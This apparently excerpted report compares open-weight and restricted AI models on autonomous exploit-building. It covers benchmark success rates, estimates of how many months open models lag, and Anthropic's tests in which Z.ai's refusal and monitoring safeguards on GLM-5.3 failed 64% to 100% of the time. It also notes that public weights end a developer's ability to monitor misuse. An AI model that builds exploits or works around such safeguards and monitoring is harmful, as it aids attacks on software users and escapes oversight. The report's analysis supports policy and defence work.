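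Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after its release, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits without human help, much as Mythos Preview can. On the V8 bugs in ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Vonk (2026) in *Open weights, no brakes*. In a second test, on open-source programs from OSS-Fuzz, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had both scored zero. A researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision, and it combined several unknown bugs into a working attack.

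The ExploitBench results give a rough value for the protection. The later Mythos 5 had succeeded in 132.

| Restricted model | Its success rate | GLM-5.3 | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 13.7% | 12.2% | 1.5 points |
| Mythos 5 | 32.2% | 12.2% | 20.0 points |

Keeping Mythos Preview from the public now achieves almost nothing on this measure, and the 1.5 points could easily be chance. Restricting its successor still makes a difference. The figures come from separate reports and cover one piece of software, so they are only a guide. They suggest that trusted access gains time, and that a company has to keep restricting newer models to gain more.

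Two government institutes have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind leading closed models in cyber capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security exercises and a simulated company network of about 20 computers, on which an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute CAISI matched the open model GLM-5.2 to the same closed model as AISI did.

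| Open model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI's exercises, CAISI's cyber tests | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's exercises | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's simulated network | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic's exploit tests | Under 5 months |

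AISI considers its network result weaker evidence than the exercise results because it has fewer networks. It also warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would match the jump Mythos Preview made in April. On Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 matched that jump within weeks of the warning. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting a free competitor as dangerous, but its estimate of the gap is consistent with the institutes' estimates.

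Four to seven months is long enough for an organisation that installs patches promptly, but too short for much open-source software. Most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported by late May still had no known patch in November, and by then the open models had caught up with the model Anthropic had used to find many of them.

An open corpus may also shorten the lead. Axios reported that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 partly by having it practise cyber tasks, and Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from later training. Z.ai may or may not have taken its practice tasks from public bugs, but nothing would have stopped it. A company that restricts its model but leaves the data open can't stop a competitor from training on that data and giving away the resulting model.

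### Safeguards on a model anyone can download

Reuters' Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. In Anthropic's simulated tests, these safeguards failed between 64% and 100% of the time, while those on Claude models held against the same attempts. Even good safeguards would be hard to maintain once the weights are public, because the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users, as AISI points out.

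Open models are cheap too. One run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

Z.ai presents all this as an advantage. It argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools for cyber defence, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control them. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Its release weakens trusted access, but it also helps people whom trusted access leaves out. GLM-5.3 may be the best model that the self-taught testers in Lagos can use without asking anyone's permission.

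There is little public evidence of harm so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, but it does so only slightly. A month is a short time to investigate an attack, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with its developer, so investigators might never learn which model was used.

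### The position in December 2026

The closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

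The institute ran the test with the safeguards off and no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack. Even so, the institute says the result supports the "Critical" cyber rating OpenAI gave both models, and it shows how much now depends on the filters and on vetting users. If open models stay four to seven months behind, a downloadable model with similar abilities would appear in the first half of 2027.

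In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. It later released other capable models to the public with filters that block most security work. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

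The pause makes the choice of members for the Cyber Verification Program more important. Anthropic had promised members its new models as they appear, and if it keeps that promise during the pause, they will have tools that nobody else can get from the company. The programme would be less necessary if filters could distinguish a maintainer's request from an attacker's, but filters strict enough to stop criminals currently stop many defenders too.
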